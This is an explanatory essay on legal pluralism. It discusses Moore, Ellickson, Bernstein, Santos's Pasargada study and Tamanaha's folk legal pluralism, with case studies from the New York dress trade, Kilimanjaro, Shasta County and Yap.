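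Credit moved around the trade in much the same way. Contractors borrowed from their own workers, many of whom had savings, and lent to production men who wanted to invest in outside deals. They also let jobbers pay months late, which amounted to an interest-free loan.

Moore calls these relationships "fictive friendships". The gifts looked voluntary, and no one could have sued for them, but a contractor who stopped giving them would soon have been out of business. She accepts that the payments could be called bribery. Her point is that they bound people, whether one calls them that or moral obligations.

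State law still affected dealings in the workroom. The business agent had something to offer only because he could have enforced the contract, and the contractor's patience was a favour to the jobber only because the debt was legally due. People used their legal rights to bargain. They departed from the union contract on hours and wages, but labour law still determined who had power over whom. Moore relied so heavily on one informant that she could not show how common the arrangement was, and she does not show what would have happened if an agent had insisted on the contract.

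### Land reform on Kilimanjaro

Moore did fieldwork in 1968 and 1969 among the Chagga, coffee farmers on the slopes of Mount Kilimanjaro in Tanzania. The newly independent government was trying to build socialism by legislation, and she studied the effects of three of its measures.

An act of 1963 abolished private freehold ownership. The government reasoned that land was a gift of God and belonged to everyone, so as everyone's representative it converted freeholds into leases from itself. Hardly anything changed on Kilimanjaro, where people lived on the same plots with the same rights as before. They continued to sell land. In law they were now selling rights to use it, but most farmers and even court staff did not make that distinction. The act appeared to forbid selling unused plots, but people could put up a small building on the plot and sell that.

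Moore found only three groups that the act had directly affected. Tenants of the church received the land they occupied. Holders of small unimproved plots were in a weaker position. The third group was families whose ancestors had borrowed land from another lineage. These families paid a yearly gift of beer or produce, called *masiro*, to acknowledge the lender as the true owner. The lender could reclaim the land at any time by paying for the coffee trees, banana plants and buildings on it. After the act, borrowers began to demand that lenders pay at once or give up their claim. Lenders usually didn't have the cash, so they lost the land.

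Population growth had a far greater effect than the act. Moore estimates there were perhaps 100,000 Chagga in 1890 and about 400,000 when she was there. A newcomer could once get land from a chief or a friendly lineage. By the 1960s a man had to buy it, inherit it or receive it from his father, and few could afford to buy. This made men more dependent on their relatives. Fathers in the district customarily gave a son a plot when he married, but a son could not sue his father for one. A man who wanted to sell land had to offer it to his brothers first.

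Moore named the semi-autonomous field here the "lineage-neighborhood complex". Its sanctions were severe. A man who had fallen out with his kin and neighbours could get no loan when he was in debt. If he went to court over land that was plainly his, his witnesses might never turn up. The kin and neighbours enforced several kinds of rules. They upheld a father's decisions about land, which no court would have enforced. They held hearings on witchcraft, which were illegal. They also made people respect garden boundaries and support poor relatives, as state law required.

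The other two measures were no more effective. At the end of 1964 the ruling party divided the country into cells of ten households, each with an elected leader who reported to the party. On Kilimanjaro the members of a cell were already neighbours and relatives. They had reason to stay on good terms with the leader, because his word helped in court, but he had no land to give out, and the important gifts of meat and beer still went to the senior man of the family. The government also abolished the position of chief in 1963, but the chiefs' families had been able to pay for schooling, and many of the former chiefs' educated relatives and associates moved into the new administration.

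This is better evidence than the dress trade, because Moore watched it herself and could compare life before and after a change in the law. But it is a weak test of what legislation can do. The 1963 act targeted landlords who exploited tenant farmers, and there were few such estates among the people she studied. It required little of ordinary Chagga farmers, so they had little to resist. When the act gave people a useful advantage, as it did the borrowers, they used it, and the older rule collapsed within a few years.

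Griffiths took the semi-autonomous social field from Moore, but she also stopped short of his conclusion that its rules are law. She thought Pospisil was right that groups everywhere make and enforce rules, but she hesitated to call all of them law. Governments constantly use legislation to try to change how people live, and a researcher who wants to know whether they succeed has to keep the state's rules apart from the others. Throughout the article she writes of "legal", "non-legal" and "illegal" rules.

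### Cattle ranchers and diamond dealers

Two later studies of American communities support Moore's findings and examine the official law more closely. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Robert Ellickson (1986) set out to test the economist Ronald Coase's argument about a hypothetical rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the fences and the size of the herd will be the same whether or not the law makes the rancher pay for the damage. When a fence costs less than the damage, the rancher will build it if he is liable, and the farmer will pay him to build it if he isn't.

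Ellickson chose to study Shasta County in northern California because the rule on straying cattle had changed there. Most of the county is "open range", where an owner is not liable if cattle accidentally wander onto unfenced land. Since 1945 the county's elected board has had the power to "close" the range in a particular area, which makes owners liable for any damage their cattle do there, even without fault. The board closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain in 1973. In 1982 it rejected a petition to close the neighbouring Oak Run area. Ellickson interviewed residents of both areas, mostly that year, so he could compare an actual change in the law with a threatened one.

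The change had no effect on the quality of the fences between ranches and farms. Coase's argument implies the same result, but it came about because people mostly ignored the new rule, not because they bargained around it. Learning and enforcing the law takes time and money, and a stray cow is a small matter between people who will be neighbours for years. They followed informal norms instead. Good neighbours were expected to tolerate minor harms and keep a rough mental account of who owed whom a favour. When someone refused to cooperate, the others relied on self-help.

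The norms survived in Shasta County even though the community was neither old nor settled. Its population rose from 78,000 to 116,000 during the 1970s, and in 1981 it had the highest divorce rate in California. Many newcomers were retirees or people from the cities who lived on a few acres in the foothills. Ellickson found that they admired the cattlemen and their traditional ways, which may help explain why the norms survived.

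Ellickson ties his result to minor harms between people with continuing relationships, so it is weak evidence about strangers or ruinous losses. Residents also fought hard over the petition to close the range at Oak Run, which suggests that they thought the law mattered. The ranchers who let their herds roam in the mountains had the most to lose from closure. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's book on the research, connects his findings to Griffiths's attack on legal centralism, but it also cites passages in which Ellickson concedes that law in turn affects informal order. Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, adds historical evidence from British settler societies and criticizes both Coase and Ellickson for explaining people's conduct by rational self-interest.

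Unlike Ellickson's neighbours, who scarcely knew the law, diamond dealers knew it and chose to avoid it. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes how they did so, based on interviews at the Diamond Dealers Club in New York and the club's rules. Dealers made large sales by oral agreement, and the club treated a bargain as binding once they sealed it with the Yiddish phrase *mazel und broche*, "luck and blessing". When they joined, members agreed to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of the courts.

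The arbitrators relied heavily on the customs of the trade and did not publish reasons for their decisions. If the losing dealer failed to pay, the club could post his name in its trading hall and inform diamond exchanges in other countries. This was a severe penalty in a business where people hand over valuable stones on trust. Many of the dealers were Orthodox Jews who knew one another's families, so a dealer who cheated also risked his standing outside the trade.

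The club comes closer to a legal system than anything in Shasta County. It has written rules, a way of changing them and people whose job is to apply them, so it would do well on Hart's test. But it is not fully independent of the state, because the agreement to arbitrate is a contract and New York courts will generally enforce the arbitrators' awards, much as an English court may enforce the award of a Beth Din. Bernstein's study shows that traders can replace most of contract law with their own rules, but not whether those rules would work without courts, because the dealers always had courts available.

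These findings all fit Griffiths's definition, but none requires it. Ellickson called what he found "norms", and Bernstein used the word "extralegal" for the diamond trade. Both described people who regulate themselves successfully, and neither thought it necessary to call this law.

### Whether anyone believed in legal centralism

Griffiths presented his article as an attack on a dominant view. In 1993 Brian Tamanaha replied, in a passage that Shahar quotes, that the view had hardly any defenders left and that "few lawyers today would describe the law in such terms". If he was right, pluralists had been celebrating the defeat of a view that few people still held.

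According to Fabra-Zamora's *Legal Pluralism and Analytical Jurisprudence*, the opponents pluralists name are usually Hart, Raz and the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, along with earlier writers such as Jeremy Bentham and John Austin. These are mostly analytical jurists, who try to explain what law is and how it differs from morality and other social rules. Fabra-Zamora argues that the leading twentieth-century members of this tradition did not equate law with the state, or at least had the means to avoid doing so. One can describe how a legal system works without holding that all law belongs to such a system or that every such system is a state. He also observes that pluralists do not count these theorists as part of their tradition even when the theorists recognise that several legal orders can coexist, and that opposing the mainstream has become part of being a pluralist.

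Woodman takes the opposite view of the history. In 1998 he wrote that most Western legal theorists of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries had expressed or implied legal centralism until about twenty years earlier, and that the great majority still accepted it. He suggests that this is why the concept of legal pluralism developed so slowly and why its supporters argued so fiercely, since they expected lawyers to dismiss their arguments unread. He may be right, but he cites no particular theorist. The concept's slow development is also weak evidence that centralism was dominant, because lawyers may have had no professional use for the concept.

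Woodman gets some support from Roberts, a critic of pluralism, who recalls that anthropologists had long studied local institutions and norms in the colonies, while academic lawyers seldom had. This shows what lawyers neglected, which is not quite the same as what they believed. A judge such as Prendergast, who denied that Māori custom was law, is better evidence of their beliefs.

Much of the disagreement arises because Griffiths combined several claims in one definition. He defined legal centralism as the view that law belongs to the state alone, that it is the same for everyone, that one set of institutions administers it, that other rules are subordinate to it, and that all of this is as it should be. Very few lawyers can have believed all of these claims. Anyone who practised in colonial Lagos or India, for example, would have known that state law was not the same for everyone. Raz said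 that legal officials *claim* supremacy over other rules, without endorsing that claim. Tamanaha and Fabra-Zamora are right to object to the full definition.

Griffiths most needed to defeat the claim that only the state's law is law. It had at least one prominent defender in 1993, Tamanaha. Shahar reports that in the same article Tamanaha argued that law is distinguished by its connection with state institutions, and that scholars should reserve the word for state law. He later changed his mind, but while he was defending this claim he could not reasonably call the central part of the view a dead issue.

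Griffiths's positive argument doesn't depend on how many people were legal centralists. Even if no one had ever held that view, the dress trade and the Chagga lineages would have regulated themselves just as effectively, and Griffiths would still have needed to give a reason for calling their rules law.

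## Santos on overlapping laws and how people mix them

In *The Law of the Oppressed* (1977), the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos defined rules as law only if a third party can apply them to disputes. This is narrower than the definition Griffiths gave nine years later, which counted all self-regulation as law. Santos developed his definition to describe a squatter settlement in Rio de Janeiro where he had lived for three months in 1970. He called the settlement Pasargada, a name from a poem by Manuel Bandeira.

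### House sales in Pasargada

Pasargada began around 1932 as a few shacks on a hill above farmland. By the 1970s more than 50,000 people lived there, many of them workers in nearby factories, and most buildings were made of brick and cement. The state owned the land, so the residents occupied it illegally under Brazilian law. They also could not legally sell their houses, because a house could not be sold without the land under it. Residents sold their houses anyway, and some sold single rooms.

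A buyer and seller could go to the Residents' Association to make a sale secure. The government had helped create the association in the 1960s so that residents could organise public works. At first it could also authorise house repairs and demolish unauthorised buildings. Its president was a storekeeper who had learned to read and write as an adult. The association had no legal power to certify sales or judge disputes, but its office had a flag, a typewriter, files and rubber stamps, and its directors spoke of its "official character". People came to treat it as the authority on land and housing throughout the settlement.

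One man wanted to sell a house he had built. Brazilian law required his wife's consent, but she had left him nine months earlier, and both he and the buyer worried that she might try to undo the sale. The husband told the president that he did not know where she was and that her consent hardly mattered, since he had built the house by his own efforts and she had signed no receipts for the materials. The president considered him honest and disapproved of the wife, who had left with another man, but he said that nine months was not very long. He suggested that the couple's eldest son, an adult, sign the contract as a third witness, so that if the wife later challenged the sale, she would be acting against her son as well as her husband.

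The two men agreed and drew up the contract at once. It stated that the wife had disappeared without notice, that the husband had built the house himself, and that he was selling it free of other claims. The buyer would make a first payment and then pay the rest monthly.

Usually, an official of the association types the contract and the president reads it aloud. The parties sign in front of him, or leave a fingerprint if they cannot write, and two witnesses also sign. The president stamps the document, files one copy and gives the parties another. Santos calls this ratification and compares it to the work of a notary. The president can also suggest terms, such as more time to pay if the poorer party has accepted a particularly hard bargain.

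The contract called the house a *benfeitoria*, a term in Brazilian property law for an improvement to land or some other thing. Knowingly selling state land was a crime, and the term indicated to any official who read the contract that only the building was for sale. The residents understood among themselves that the land was included. They had also reversed the legal rule attached to the term, because in Brazilian law a permanent building is the standard example of an improvement that nobody can sell without the land.

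Santos describes Pasargada's law as inverting the state's "basic norm" on land. Everyone in Pasargada was a squatter under state law, but under the settlement's own rules, people who held their plots in the accepted way were owners, and only those who broke the rules were squatters. One man built a shack where the association stored pipes for public works. The association treated him much as the state treated Pasargada. It let him stay because he needed shelter, but required him to sign a declaration that he would leave whenever it needed the space and would not sell without its permission.

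The association also settled disputes about land and housing. The president first checked that the property lay in Pasargada, then sent the other party a written invitation to discuss "matters of his interest". He heard both sides in a back room and gave a decision. In one case, a man had sold his shack by instalments, and the buyer had handed one instalment to the seller's wife, who spent it. She had also slept with the buyer's brother. The seller killed her and demanded the shack back. He was hiding from the police, so his sister came to the hearing in his place. The president ruled only on the shack. He held that the sale should stand because the buyer had acted in good faith, but that the seller should not lose money because the buyer had paid the wrong person.

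The association had little power to enforce such decisions. It sometimes threatened to call the police but seldom did, because the residents distrusted them. The president told Santos that people hardly ever refused outright to cooperate, but Santos could not check whether that was true. He also never saw the association refuse to ratify a contract. Santos watched the procedure and spoke the language, so his account of it is convincing. He is more speculative about what it meant to the residents. For example, he compares the thump of the rubber stamp to an angry father banging the table, but cites no resident who felt that way.

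### Rhetoric, bureaucracy and violence

Santos defined law as a body of regular procedures and normative standards that a group considers "justiciable" and that helps to create and prevent disputes and to settle them through argument, with or without force. He took the word "justiciable" from the legal theorist Hermann Kantorowicz, who used it for rules that people consider fit for a judicial body to apply in a definite procedure. Kantorowicz used "judicial body" very loosely, to include state judges, village headmen, priests, arbitrators, sports umpires and gang leaders. Santos welcomed this breadth but insisted that a third party be able to apply the standards to a dispute by some regular procedure.

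Law helps to create disputes as well as prevent them. When the president of the association foresaw a problem and added a clause to a contract, he made a quarrel over that problem less likely, but he also gave the parties another term they could break.

This definition separates cases that Griffiths's definition groups together. The arbitrators of the New York diamond trade apply law by Santos's test. The ranchers of Shasta County do not, at least when they settle matters between themselves by keeping a mental account of favours, because nobody hears the case. The gifts in the dress trade do not count as law either, for the same reason. In the invented land sale, the credit association's committee applies law, and so do the elders if they hear villagers' disputes in a settled way. Unlike Hart, Santos does not require a procedure for changing the rules.

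In his later work, including *Toward a New Legal Common Sense* (2020), Santos divides law into three components. Rhetoric secures compliance by persuading people, bureaucracy by imposing decisions through standard procedures, and violence by threatening physical force. Every legal order combines them, but the proportions differ.

Pasargada's law was mostly rhetoric. The president had to find a solution that both parties would accept, so he argued from what was fair and what a reasonable resident would do. There was a little bureaucracy, though even the number of stamps on a contract varied, and hardly any violence apart from the threat of the police. State courts rely much more on bureaucracy and violence. A judge with bailiffs does not have to persuade the loser, and a notary who needs a wife's signature can refuse to proceed without it. Santos thought the components trade off against each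 other, so officials who can rely on procedure and force leave less room for argument.

Santos's comparison is informal, since he compares one settlement he had studied closely with a general picture of courts in capitalist states. State courts also depend on persuasion at times, as when a judge urges the parties to reach an agreement. But the scheme lets a researcher describe state and non-state law in the same terms, without treating either as a defective version of the other.

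### Law as a map

Santos then asked why the same event looks different under different laws. In *Law: A Map of Misreading* (1987), he compared laws to maps. A map has to distort the ground to be useful, because one that showed everything would be as large as the ground. Mapmakers distort it through their choice of scale, projection and symbols, and Santos found an equivalent of each in law. He kept the comparison in a chapter of the 2020 edition of his book.

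A large-scale map shows a small area in detail, such as the streets of a village. A small-scale map may show a whole continent and leave the village out. Santos calls local law large-scale, state law medium-scale and world law small-scale. He gives the example of a labour dispute in a factory that works under contract for a multinational company:

- The factory's own code regulates work in great detail to maintain discipline. At this scale the dispute is a central event, because preventing and settling such disputes is what the code is for.
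- Under national labour law, the dispute is one episode in industrial relations, which also involve inflation, wage policy and the balance of power between unions, employers and the government.
- Under the international rules and contracts that govern the company's production, the dispute is a minor detail. If it goes on too long, the company can move the work to another country.

Workers tend to see the dispute mainly at the scale of the factory, union leaders at the national scale, and the multinational's managers at the world scale. They may therefore disagree about what happened before they discuss who is right. A settlement that satisfies the union under national law could leave the workers' original grievance unresolved, and would not stop the company from leaving.

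A map's projection determines which features it shows accurately. The Mercator projection preserves compass directions, which helps sailors, but it makes Greenland look about as big as Africa. Santos argues that each legal order is likewise organised around one kind of fact. Modern state law is built around private market dealings, so it is most precise about contracts and less precise about matters further from them. The law of Rio's squatter settlements is built around land and housing, which helps explain why Pasargada's association had detailed rules for selling one room of a house but told people who reported crimes to go to the police.

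Symbolization is the choice of signs. Santos contrasts a "Homeric" style of law, which turns life into a series of separate formal acts described in abstract terms, with a "biblical" style, which uses vivid, emotional language and keeps acts in their context. State law mostly uses the first style. In a document from Pasargada that illustrates the second, a paralysed man left his house to a couple who had cared for him and repeatedly described how much love and attention they had given him. Santos thinks the repetition served a legal purpose by presenting the gift as payment for services, which the man's wife or heirs would find harder to challenge.

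The comparison with maps has a limit, because laws partly make the things they describe. A mapmaker's error does not move the coast, but a state that declares a settlement illegal can refuse to supply water and send in bulldozers. There is therefore no neutral standard against which to check all laws. The comparison best explains why people who rely on different laws talk past each other. The review *A New Conception of Law* questions what the "new conception" that Santos announced is. The map comparison alone does not supply one, because it shows how laws differ but not how to tell which maps are laws.

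### Interlegality in Brazil and Ecuador

Santos introduced the term "interlegality" to describe how people experience legal pluralism. People rarely use one legal order at a time. Several mix in their minds and actions, both in a crisis and in ordinary life. A researcher who only lists the legal orders present in a place will miss this mixing.

The abandoned husband's sale shows this mixture well. He argued from Pasargada's morality when he said he had built the house by his own efforts, and from state law when he pointed out that his wife had signed no receipts. The president's solution had to work in both settings, because the two men wanted the association to reject any complaint from her and also hoped that the state's institutions would respect its decision. It would be hard to say which sentences in their contract belonged to which legal order.

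Griffiths defined legal pluralism by behaviour that follows more than one legal order, so a researcher must be able to tell the orders apart. He knew that social fields overlap and influence each other, and Moore's description of the dress trade gives many examples. But his definition emphasises how many orders there are, whereas Santos was more interested in what happens when one person uses several at once. The two approaches are compatible, and interlegality even depends on distinguishing between orders much as Griffiths did, because nobody could recognise a mixture of state law and Pasargada law without some idea of what each contains.

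In Ecuador people mix state and customary law under a constitution that has, since 1998, recognised the power of indigenous authorities to settle their communities' internal disputes by their own rules. In 2010 an assembly in the highland community of La Cocha found five young men responsible for a killing and punished them under customary law. State prosecutors then charged the same men. The victim's brother, a member of an indigenous community, relied on the state's constitution to challenge this overlap, asking the Constitutional Court whether the community had the power to decide the case. In 2014 the court ruled that only the state could try crimes against life, although the community could deal with the effects of the killing on its own members. Field research on everyday disputes in Ecuador also describes them as interlegality, not as a choice between two closed systems.

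Santos later found similar mixtures within Mozambique's state law. *The Heterogeneous State and Legal Pluralism in Mozambique* (2006) draws on research he directed from 1996 to 2002 with João Carlos Trindade, a judge of the country's Supreme Court. Santos described state institutions that combined colonial, socialist and customary ideas of law.

### Whether legal pluralism is progressive

In the Pasargada study, Santos criticised state law but also warned against romanticising the settlement's own law. Brazil was a military dictatorship at the time, and Santos, working from Marxist theory, described state law as an instrument of class rule. He hoped a socialist society might adopt some features of Pasargada's law, which was cheap, quick and easy to understand. But better-off residents ran the association, and its rules shared the state's respect for private property. The state may even have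 benefited, because the association spared the official courts the work of hearing the settlement's disputes and taught people to respect law and order. However, orderly property rights also made the settlement harder to demolish.

Santos concluded that the political value of unofficial law depends on its aims and the class it serves. He contrasted Pasargada, where people adapted to the system, with the popular courts that slum residents and others set up in Portugal after the revolution of 1974. Those courts openly claimed a right to housing that official law denied. In later books he denied that legal pluralism is progressive in itself, since some non-state legal orders are more oppressive than the state's. He judged legal orders instead by whether they serve "regulation" or "emancipation". *Sociología jurídica crítica* (Santos, 2009) opens with the claim that the tension between the two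 has disappeared in Western modernity.

Nobody asked the missing wife for her side, and the president relied partly on her bad reputation when he helped make the sale secure. Santos analyses the case mainly as an example of flexible procedure and writes that she had no moral grounds for insisting that the sale needed her consent. Brazilian law was expensive and formal, but it would have protected her better.

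Sara Araújo, a Portuguese sociologist of law who works in Santos's tradition, makes gender central to her analysis. In *Law as Imagination* (2025) she observes that earlier debates on informal justice paid much more attention to class than to gender or race. She argues that official recognition of non-state law has often been a form of control. Colonial governments asked chiefs and elders what the custom was, and so recorded a version that suited older men. She similarly criticises the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme, which took up the language of legal pluralism in the 2000s after programmes to reform state courts had disappointed them. In her view, they used local justice as a cheaper way to carry out policies decided elsewhere.

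From her fieldwork in Mozambique and East Timor, Araújo reports that women move between state, customary and religious authorities and negotiate with all of them. She does not conclude that states should abolish custom. She uses Santos's term interlegality for the way local, national and global laws overlap and change one another, and "forum shopping" for individuals choosing the authority they expect to give them the best outcome. Her claim about control is stronger as an account of who decides which customs count than as a prediction of who will benefit. In the Lagos inheritance case, a judge applied the repugnancy test, which Araújo cites as an instrument of control, and a woman's only child received half a house as a result.

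In *Legal Pluralism as Co-Presence* (2025), Araújo takes up the map comparison and argues that unfamiliar legal maps can show people other ways of organising society. She calls legal centralism "a Eurocentric instrument that limits political imagination". She deliberately avoids what she calls the endless debate about what law is, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn from other people's institutions. But "co-presence", her idea that different legal worlds are valid at the same time, gives no guidance when those worlds conflict on a question that needs one answer, such as whether the wife's consent was necessary for the sale.

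### Tamanaha's objection

In 2000 Tamanaha argued that Santos's definition still could not separate law from other kinds of social ordering. Many institutions apply standards to disputes by regular procedures, including a university committee that hears a plagiarism charge and a football league that hears an appeal against a suspension. Santos's definition seems to make them all legal institutions. *A Post-Westphalian Conception of Law* argues that legal theory should look beyond the state, but it lists Pasargada law, Santos's main example, among the forms that "one might quibble about including" in a survey of the world's legal orders.

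Santos considered why such orders should be called law and answered, "Why not?" He pointed out that people use the word "medicine" for herbal and traditional healing as well as for what hospitals do. But the word can cover both because herbalists and surgeons both try to heal people. For the comparison to hold, Santos would need to name something that legal orders have in common in the same way.

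His 1977 definition offers a better reply because it requires that a third party can hear a dispute and decide it by argument from accepted standards in every legal order. Table manners and fashion do not count as law under this definition, since there is no procedure for bringing a complaint about them. Tamanaha's criticism is more damaging to Santos's later work, in which he also finds law in the household, the workplace and the market. A family may have strict rules about who cooks and who controls the money, but few families have a regular procedure for hearing complaints about them. Santos would have to either drop much of this "domestic law" or give up the requirement that made his definition useful.

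Even the narrower definition includes the football league. Santos could accept that, as he accepted Kantorowicz's umpires, because he wanted to compare how third parties persuade people to accept their decisions. That is a good reason to study umpires alongside judges, but it does not show that umpires apply law.

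## Tamanaha on law as what people call law

Brian Tamanaha holds that law is whatever people in a given setting collectively recognise as law, and that no theorist's definition can do better. By this test, Islamic jurists apply law, because Muslims regard sharia as law whether or not a state agrees, but umpires do not, because hardly anyone regards the rules of a game as law. Tamanaha developed this view over about thirty years, and much of it goes back to a job he held before he had heard of legal pluralism as an academic subject.

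### A government lawyer in Yap

Yap is a group of islands in the western Pacific and one of the four states of the Federated States of Micronesia. The United States governed the region for decades after the Second World War and brought its own law with it. Tamanaha, who grew up in Hawaii, served in Yap early in his career as assistant attorney general. In *A Post-Westphalian Conception of Law*, William Twining quotes his account of how badly the state's law fitted the way people lived:

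| Matter | The state's law | Yapese practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | A ban on discrimination | A thriving caste system |
| Disputes | Two sides argue against each other in court | People look for consensus |
| Crime | Only the state may use force, so a community that punishes an offender is breaking the law | The community itself has to respond |
| Land | Ownership and mortgages on the American model | Overlapping rights to possess land, use it and have a say in it, with the chief and the community both owning it |
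| Elections | Open to any candidate | Most candidates stood unopposed, because nobody could win without the approval of traditional leaders |

Most of the people who ran the legal system were American expatriates. Judges wrote in legal English, though many Yapese knew little English and some knew none, and they relied on American case law that had no parallel in Micronesian life. Many people feared or avoided the state's law, which Tamanaha called "an alien presence in their midst". Tamanaha (2021) recalls in *Scientific Versus Folk Legal Pluralism* that customary law dealt with a range of legal matters, often more effectively than the state.

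The state's law in Yap neither reflected the society it governed nor kept order there, contrary to two common assumptions about law in Western legal theory. Tamanaha still regarded it as law because officials were carrying on the activities of a legal system. Twining mentions a possible reply, that the state's law was effective in a minimal sense because it operated and nobody challenged it, but few people organised their lives by it.

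The Yapese clearly considered their own customs, procedures and institutions to be law, and for Tamanaha that is enough to make Yap legally plural. He does not need to find out whether Yapese custom has Hart's secondary rules or whether the state recognises it. The state does recognise it. *Article III* of the Yap State Constitution provides for two councils of chiefs to deal with tradition and custom, requires "due recognition" of custom, and rules out any reading of the constitution that would invalidate a recognised custom. Devpolicy Blog's *Renewal of custom and tradition in Micronesia's legal systems* (2023) adds that legislation in Yap obliges family elders to try to resolve any matter that arises in the family. Elsewhere in the region that duty rests on custom alone. Griffiths would have had to separate the custom that the state recognises from the custom that binds people without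 state recognition, whereas on Tamanaha's test both are law because people consider them law.

### What the 1993 article said

After moving into academic work, Tamanaha published "The Folly of the 'Social Scientific' Concept of Legal Pluralism" (1993). Many readers took it as a rejection of non-state law. Shahar describes it as proposing to reserve the word "law" for state law, and von Benda-Beckmann says it takes a lawyer's definition, on which law is law "as defined by us". Pirie's *Beyond pluralism* (2022) includes it in the "trenchant criticism" that Griffiths's article attracted.

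Tamanaha wrote in 2021 that this was a misreading, and partly his own fault. He now finds the article "obnoxious in tone", overconfident and less than fully informed, and thinks its vehemence misled people. He says he was attacking the social scientific concept named in the title, with which theorists such as Griffiths tried to define law for a science of society, and that he had never denied that non-state law exists.

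As proof he quotes the article's conclusion, which describes "a compelling intuitive impulse" to call some norms and institutions for settling disputes "law or law-like". He had in mind those of pre-state societies, and of former colonies where local institutions matter more than a weak state. He wrote that these "can and should be called law or law-like".

The passage refutes the claim that he rejected non-state law altogether, and it fits Yap exactly. But it is more cautious than his later view. "Law-like" is weaker than "law", and the passage covers only places where the state is weak or absent. That excludes a rabbinical court in New York and a sharia council in London, both of which he now counts as applying law. Readers therefore had some reason to conclude that he reserved the word for state law in countries with strong states.

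Griffiths, whom the article attacked, gave up the concept of legal pluralism in 2006. He named the article and a later one by Tamanaha among the works that had changed his mind.

### From Hart's theory to folk legal pluralism

In a 2000 article, Tamanaha proposed a "non-essentialist" account of law, which does not look for features that all law must have. Von Benda-Beckmann quotes him as saying that law is "whatever people identify and treat through their social practices as 'law'", or as *Recht*, *droit* and so on in other languages.

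Tamanaha developed the idea in *A General Jurisprudence of Law and Society* (2001), the book that Twining reviews. He started from Hart's theory and removed most of its conditions, including the requirements that people generally obey the primary rules and that officials accept the secondary rules. He also dropped any assumption that law serves a purpose such as keeping order. He kept the union of primary and secondary rules, but only as a description of state law. In his view, other kinds of law need not have institutions or form a system.

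In *Legal Pluralism Explained*, Tamanaha (2021) gave the position its present name, folk legal pluralism, and contrasted it with abstract legal pluralism. An abstract legal pluralist defines law and then finds many examples of that one thing in a society, as Griffiths did with self-regulation. A folk legal pluralist looks for the different kinds of law that people in the society recognise, which may have no features in common. The pair of terms goes back to a 1984 essay in which Griffiths contrasted scientific and folk legal pluralism.

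### Why Tamanaha rejects definitions

Law is a social artefact, something that exists because people make it and treat it as law. Tamanaha's *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations* (2021) uses a chair as its simplest example of an artefact. A standard definition of a chair, "a seat with legs and a back", combines a function with a form. This definition includes sofas and excludes beanbag chairs, although nobody has trouble telling which of these is called a chair.

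Tamanaha divides definitions of law, which combine function and form, into two groups. Ehrlich and Griffiths defined law by its function of ordering life inside groups. Galanter, following Hart, defined it as a system of rules with institutions to apply them. Both kinds of definition are overinclusive, meaning that they count far too much as law. They can also leave out too much. On Tamanaha's reading, Hart's theory excludes customary and international law, which people all over the world call law.

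Tamanaha thinks better drafting would not help, because artefacts change. Over two thousand years the Catholic Church has judged marriages and wills across Western Europe, lost that authority to states, and become the government of a small state of its own. Law has varied just as much, so a list of features that fits it in one century or country will fail in another. He also finds the usual method circular. Flores (2023) explains in *O pluralismo jurídico de Brian Tamanaha* that a theorist has to assume what law is to choose the examples to analyse, and that choice then determines the theory.

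Tamanaha's own method starts with a rough sense of what law is, just as someone must know roughly what a chair is before asking which objects people call chairs. The researcher then chooses a "social arena", Tamanaha's term for any setting whose boundaries suit the study, and finds out what people there collectively identify as law. Their shared conventions also determine who counts as a legal official and what that official must do for an act to have legal effect. If people there recognise more than one body of law, the arena is legally plural.

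For the invented land sale, this test gives a different result from Hart's. The land statute and the religious law count as law, and so does the elders' custom if the villagers regard it as law. The credit association's code does not, despite its committee and its procedure for amendments, because its members think of it as the association's rules. Tamanaha similarly counts the legal systems of France and Massachusetts as law, but not the internal rules of Saint Laurent or Harvard.

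To argue that a definition of law includes too much, Tamanaha must already know which cases count as law, and he decides that by what people call law. Von Benda-Beckmann rejects that standard. He treats a comparative concept as a tool that researchers construct and judge by its usefulness, and what judges or villagers call law as part of the material they study with it. He also accuses Tamanaha of inconsistency for writing in the 2000 article that usage "cannot dictate the construction of analytical categories" and then relying on usage to determine what law is.

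The reply is good. Tamanaha has shown that the leading definitions of law do not match what people call law. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to say what law is, but it matters much less to someone who only wants a concept for comparing Sumatra with Britain.

Pirie, an anthropologist of law, agrees with Tamanaha that the pluralists' concepts are too broad, but she thinks that form can still distinguish law from other norms. She identifies law by its "legalism", the making and use of general rules and abstract categories, which she finds in both state and non-state law. Tamanaha could ask how this criterion excludes university regulations, which are also general and abstract.

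### Community, regime and cross-polity law

Tamanaha sorts what people in many societies have recognised as law into three rough categories. He generalised them from historical cases rather than deriving them from a definition.

- **Community law** is the basic rules of life among people who live together, on matters such as property, injuries, marriage, debts and inheritance. An example is a custom by which a dead man's land passes to his brothers.
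- **Regime law** establishes and supports the power of whoever governs. An example is a law against sedition.
- **Cross-polity law** deals with matters between or across governed territories. An example is the United Nations convention on discrimination against women.

One dispute can involve several categories. When a man dies, his brothers may claim his land under custom and cite the UN declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples in support. His widow may claim a share under the state's inheritance law and rely on the convention on discrimination against women.

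The categories are most useful for explaining the history of empires. Roman, Ottoman and British rulers imposed the regime law they needed to keep power and collect revenue, and left much of community law to local people. Regime law has expanded greatly in the past two centuries, while community law still covers roughly the same matters.

The categories are less clear as a classification. Community law seems to be defined by its subject, so a state's statute on inheritance should belong to it. But Tamanaha treats the widow's statute as "state law" in contrast to community law, and elsewhere he calls all national law regime law. He has slipped from sorting laws by subject to sorting them by who made them. Flores wonders what the categories are for, since global legal pluralists draw rather similar maps and Tamanaha dismisses those as useless to practising lawyers.

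### Whose usage counts

People living on the same land may disagree about what law is. British settlers treated Australia as a country without law, while Aboriginal communities went on living by their own rules on property, injuries and marriage. In *Mabo v Queensland* (1992), an Australian court accepted that Aboriginal customary law had given people rights in land before the British arrived. In Tamanaha's view it had been law all along, because the communities that lived by it recognised it as law, and a state's officials can decide what counts as law only for their own courts.

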